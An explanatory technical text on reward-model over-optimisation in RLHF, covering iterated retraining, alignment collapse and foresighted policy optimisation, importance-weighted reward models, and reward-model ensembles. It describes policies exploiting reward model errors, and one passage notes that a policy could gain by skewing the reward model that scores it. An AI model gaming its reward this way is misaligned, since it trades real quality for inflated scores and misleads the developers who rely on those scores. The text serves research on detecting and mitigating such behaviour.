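KL penalties, resets and weight averaging change how far the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly, but they don't change the scores. Iterated RLHF also corrects the scores. After a round of training, the developer collects preferences on the policy's new outputs and trains a new reward model on those preferences.

### One round

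1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. People, or a gold model standing in for them, choose the better response in each pair.
3. A new reward model learns from these comparisons, either alone or together with those from earlier rounds.
4. The developer chooses the weights from which the next policy starts.
5. Reinforcement learning optimises that policy against the new reward model, and the result writes the responses for the next round.

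The three-response example shows why the new comparisons help. The initial model produces the exploit once in 10,000 responses, so 1,000 pairs of its responses have only an 18% chance of containing it. After a round with β at 0.5, the exploit makes up 26% of responses, and about 380 of 1,000 new pairs compare it with a better response. Over-optimisation therefore produces the data needed to correct it, provided the round doesn't go too far. Once the exploit makes up 99.4% of responses, only about 12 pairs in 1,000 compare it with anything else.

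### Where the next policy starts

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares three starting points for the next policy in step 4: the initial model, the last policy, and an interpolation between the weights at the beginning and end of the previous round. Starting from the initial model is a more drastic reset than Elastic Reset, but the policy then trains on a new reward, so it won't necessarily return to the same exploit. Starting from the last policy and measuring the KL penalty from it is a reference reset with a new reward model.

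The best start depends on how well the new reward model has corrected the error. Take the policy that produces the exploit 26% of the time, and suppose the second round again uses a β of 0.5, measured from its own start. The exploit's true reward is −5, and the second round would end with these average true rewards:

| New score for the exploit | Start from the initial model | Start from the last policy |
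|---|---|---|
| 5 (no correction) | −0.01 | −4.96 |
| 1.5 (partial correction) | 1.71 | 1.09 |
| −5 (full correction) | 1.72 | 1.99 |

The policy from the previous round has already learned to prefer the good response, which helps if the new scores are right. But it has also learned the exploit, which a partial correction to the scores doesn't remove. The same correction is enough when training starts from the initial model, where the exploit is very rare.

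Wolf and colleagues tested the three starting points with the gold-model design. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled responses to 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. Each of the four rounds ran for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty, and the researchers repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

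Starting from the initial model gave the best gold reward at a given KL divergence. Policies that continued from the last policy over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Interpolation improved on average from round to round, but it never matched starting from the initial model and could not recover the runs that had over-optimised most. The initial model did well because it had not been over-optimised, and neither of the other starts reliably recovered from earlier over-optimisation.

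Wolf and colleagues partly blame entropy collapse for the last policy's failure. They also note that returning to the initial model each round discards the previous policy's progress. Interpolation did considerably better with reward models of 160 million parameters, and they expect it could catch up over more rounds. The long rounds and weak penalty also made severe over-optimisation likely. A developer who stopped each round near its peak would have less damage to undo, and continuing from the last policy might then work much better.

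Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest 1,000 or a sample of 1,000 from all rounds. This was partly because there was more data, since the fourth reward model had 4,000 comparisons. But where the comparisons come from also matters, because even with only the latest 1,000, the fourth round was far better than the first. The first round's gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, while the gold reward of later policies stayed above zero. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every setting.

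The dataset resets in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (DR-PO) start the policy's generation from a stored partial response. This changes which responses the policy is trained on, but not its starting weights, the reference model or the reward.

### Alignment collapse

Retraining can also worsen over-optimisation. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe a feedback loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces those errors. They call this alignment collapse.

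It isn't obvious why this would happen if the labels are accurate, because retraining should lower the score of an exploit that loses its comparisons. Their simulations suggest that the reward model's capacity matters. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one could substantially improve ordinary iterated training. A model that is too small can't be right everywhere, so fitting it to the policy's latest responses can make it less accurate on others.

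Gauthier and colleagues treat the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by retraining. A policy that took this response into account would maximise an effective reward:

effective reward = r(x, y) + (effect of training the reward model on y on the policy's future average reward)

Ordinary training leaves out the second term. The term is usually negative for an overrated response, because accurate labels will lower that response's score in the next round.

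Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), puts an approximation of this term back. If U is the true reward, the simplest version adds

−γ (r − U) ‖∇r‖²

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's weights, and γ sets the strength. For a response with a score of 3, a true reward of 1 and a squared gradient of 2, a γ of 0.25 deducts 1 point. An underrated response gets a bonus instead.

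Developers don't know U, so a second version estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If retraining has just lowered a response's score from 3 to 2.4, the reward model was probably overrating it, and the correction is −0.6 times a coefficient. This assumes that the update moved the score in the right direction but not far enough.

The exact term favours any response that makes the next reward model give higher scores, so a policy could gain by skewing the reward model that scores it. The approximations avoid most of this problem because they count only a response's effect on its own score, which accurate labels push towards the correct value.

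To test FPO on a language model, Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy for 500 iterations. In each one, the policy wrote eight candidates and learned to imitate the selected one, and a frozen Llama model supplied the preferences for retraining. Another language model then compared the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

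| Method compared with ordinary iterated training | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with access to the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| FPO with the estimated error | 242 | 201 | 374 |

Excluding ties, the first version won 63% of comparisons, but it selected responses using the source of the true preferences, which a developer cannot consult for every candidate. The practical version won 55%, or 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. This gain is small, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 3% of the time.

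The experiment's setup also made collapse more likely, because the researchers retrained only the reward model's last layer. It compared the final policies only with each other, so it doesn't show that the ordinary policy had collapsed. In Wolf and colleagues' runs, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed over four rounds when the reward models learned from all the comparisons and each policy started from the initial model. This is evidence against Wang and colleagues' broader claim that policies and evaluators often end up with shared blind spots as they adapt to each other. Collapse is a risk that even very small reward models can avoid.

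### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Collecting preferences in every round is slow and expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead reuses the original comparisons and gives more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. If π₀ is the initial model, which wrote the responses, the weight of a pair is

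π(y₁|x) π(y₂|x) / (π₀(y₁|x) π₀(y₂|x))

This technique, called importance weighting, helps when a reward model is too simple to be right everywhere, but it can't reveal errors on responses that the old data doesn't cover. In the earlier length example, the true quality of an answer of L hundred words was 6L − L², and the data stopped at 200 words. The best straight line through answers of 0 to 200 words has a slope of 4. If the policy writes long answers, the weights might favour those between 150 and 200 words, where the best line has a slope of only 2.5. The score still rises with length because the data contains no answer long enough to show the decline in quality.

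The exact weights are also unusable for long responses. If the log-probability of each response in a pair has risen by 20 nats, the pair's weight is e⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁷, and that one pair dominates the training loss. The researchers therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 10¹⁷ into 1.04. With weights this close to 1, the corrected reward model is trained on almost the same loss as an ordinary one.

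The full method also resets the reference model and reinitialises the optimiser and value function each time the reward model changes. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning in every summarisation and chatbot setting. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia summariser, the average win rate over three runs rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. But most of the gain seems to come from the reference reset, as a separate set of single runs with the same model shows:

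| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, optimiser and value function reinitialised | 60.0% |
| PPO, reference reset | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model corrected once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model corrected twice | 71.7% |

Resetting the reference alone added 7.9 points, and the rest of the method added between 1 and 4. That smaller gain may be due to chance, because the win rate varied between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend, when the researchers changed how strongly they flattened the weights. The experiment is therefore better evidence for reference resets than for corrected reward models. It also suggests that reinitialising the optimiser contributes little by itself, which NVIDIA's experiments did not settle.

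Some methods let a model generate the missing labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates a small part of the reward model after every policy update and gives it the policy's internal features as an extra input. The method labels the highest-scoring response in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The paper reports gains of 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.3 points on Reddit summaries. But labels made from the reward model's own scores carry no new information about what people want. In the three-response example, the exploit scores 5 and the ordinary response 0, so this update would teach the reward model to prefer the exploit even more strongly.

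### Ensembles and averaged reward models

Another way to find errors without new labels is to train several reward models and look for disagreement. In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If three models score a response at 5, 1 and 0, its mean is 2 and its lowest score is 0. Subtracting half the variance from the mean gives −0.33. A response that all three score at 2 gets a 2 under every rule, so the mean rates the two responses equally, while the other two rules prefer the second.

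The ensembles had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. With best-of-n, the cautious rules prevented over-optimisation up to 12,500 responses per prompt, while averaging the scores failed to do so when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

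*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models work better when their members are pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. If every member gives an exploit a score of 5, the mean and the lowest score are both 5, and a penalty on variance subtracts nothing.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in a simple formula. Let each member's error be c + uⱼ, where c is common to all the members and uⱼ is its own independent error. For J members,

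variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

If both variances are 1, a single reward model has an error variance of 2. An ensemble of five reduces it to 1.2 and an ensemble of a hundred to 1.01, but no number of members can bring it below 1. The common error doesn't appear in the second formula, so it could become ten times larger without increasing the disagreement between members.

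Analysing an ensemble's scores cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If every member gives padded answers an extra 2 points, the scores are the same whether padding makes answers 2 points better or all the members overrate it. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the ensemble, such as new human comparisons or checked answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gold reward approaches its optimum as an ensemble grows if the members are unbiased, but not if they share the same flaws.

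Running several reward models also takes more compute. *WARM* averages their weights into a single model, which avoids the extra compute during training but does not remove the errors the models share. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the weights and averaging the scores of reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither method clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, ensembles came close to the results of training one reward model on all the data.

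More recent comparisons have had mixed results. Ono and colleagues tested an ensemble of three smaller reward models against a single larger one of similar total size. The ensemble did worse in all four summarisation settings, for example scoring 59.6% against the single model's 66.9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. It did better in both AlpacaFarm settings, scoring 38.3% against 26.9% with a policy of the same size.

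Some current work tries to get the benefits of an ensemble from one model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that describes each response by a set of non-negative factors, most of them close to zero. The score is a weighted sum of these factors, and training pushes many of the weights towards zero so that the model relies on fewer superficial features. The factors and weights are probability distributions, which lets the model represent its uncertainty.

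With 40,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 69.9% for an ensemble and 68.8% for a single ordinary reward model. On a test where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

Duan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a larger version. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from before and after training, and on average preferred the trained policy's answer 51% of the time and the original's 31%. They did not compare the trained policy with one trained against an ordinary reward model, so their verdicts don't show how much of the improvement came from the new design.
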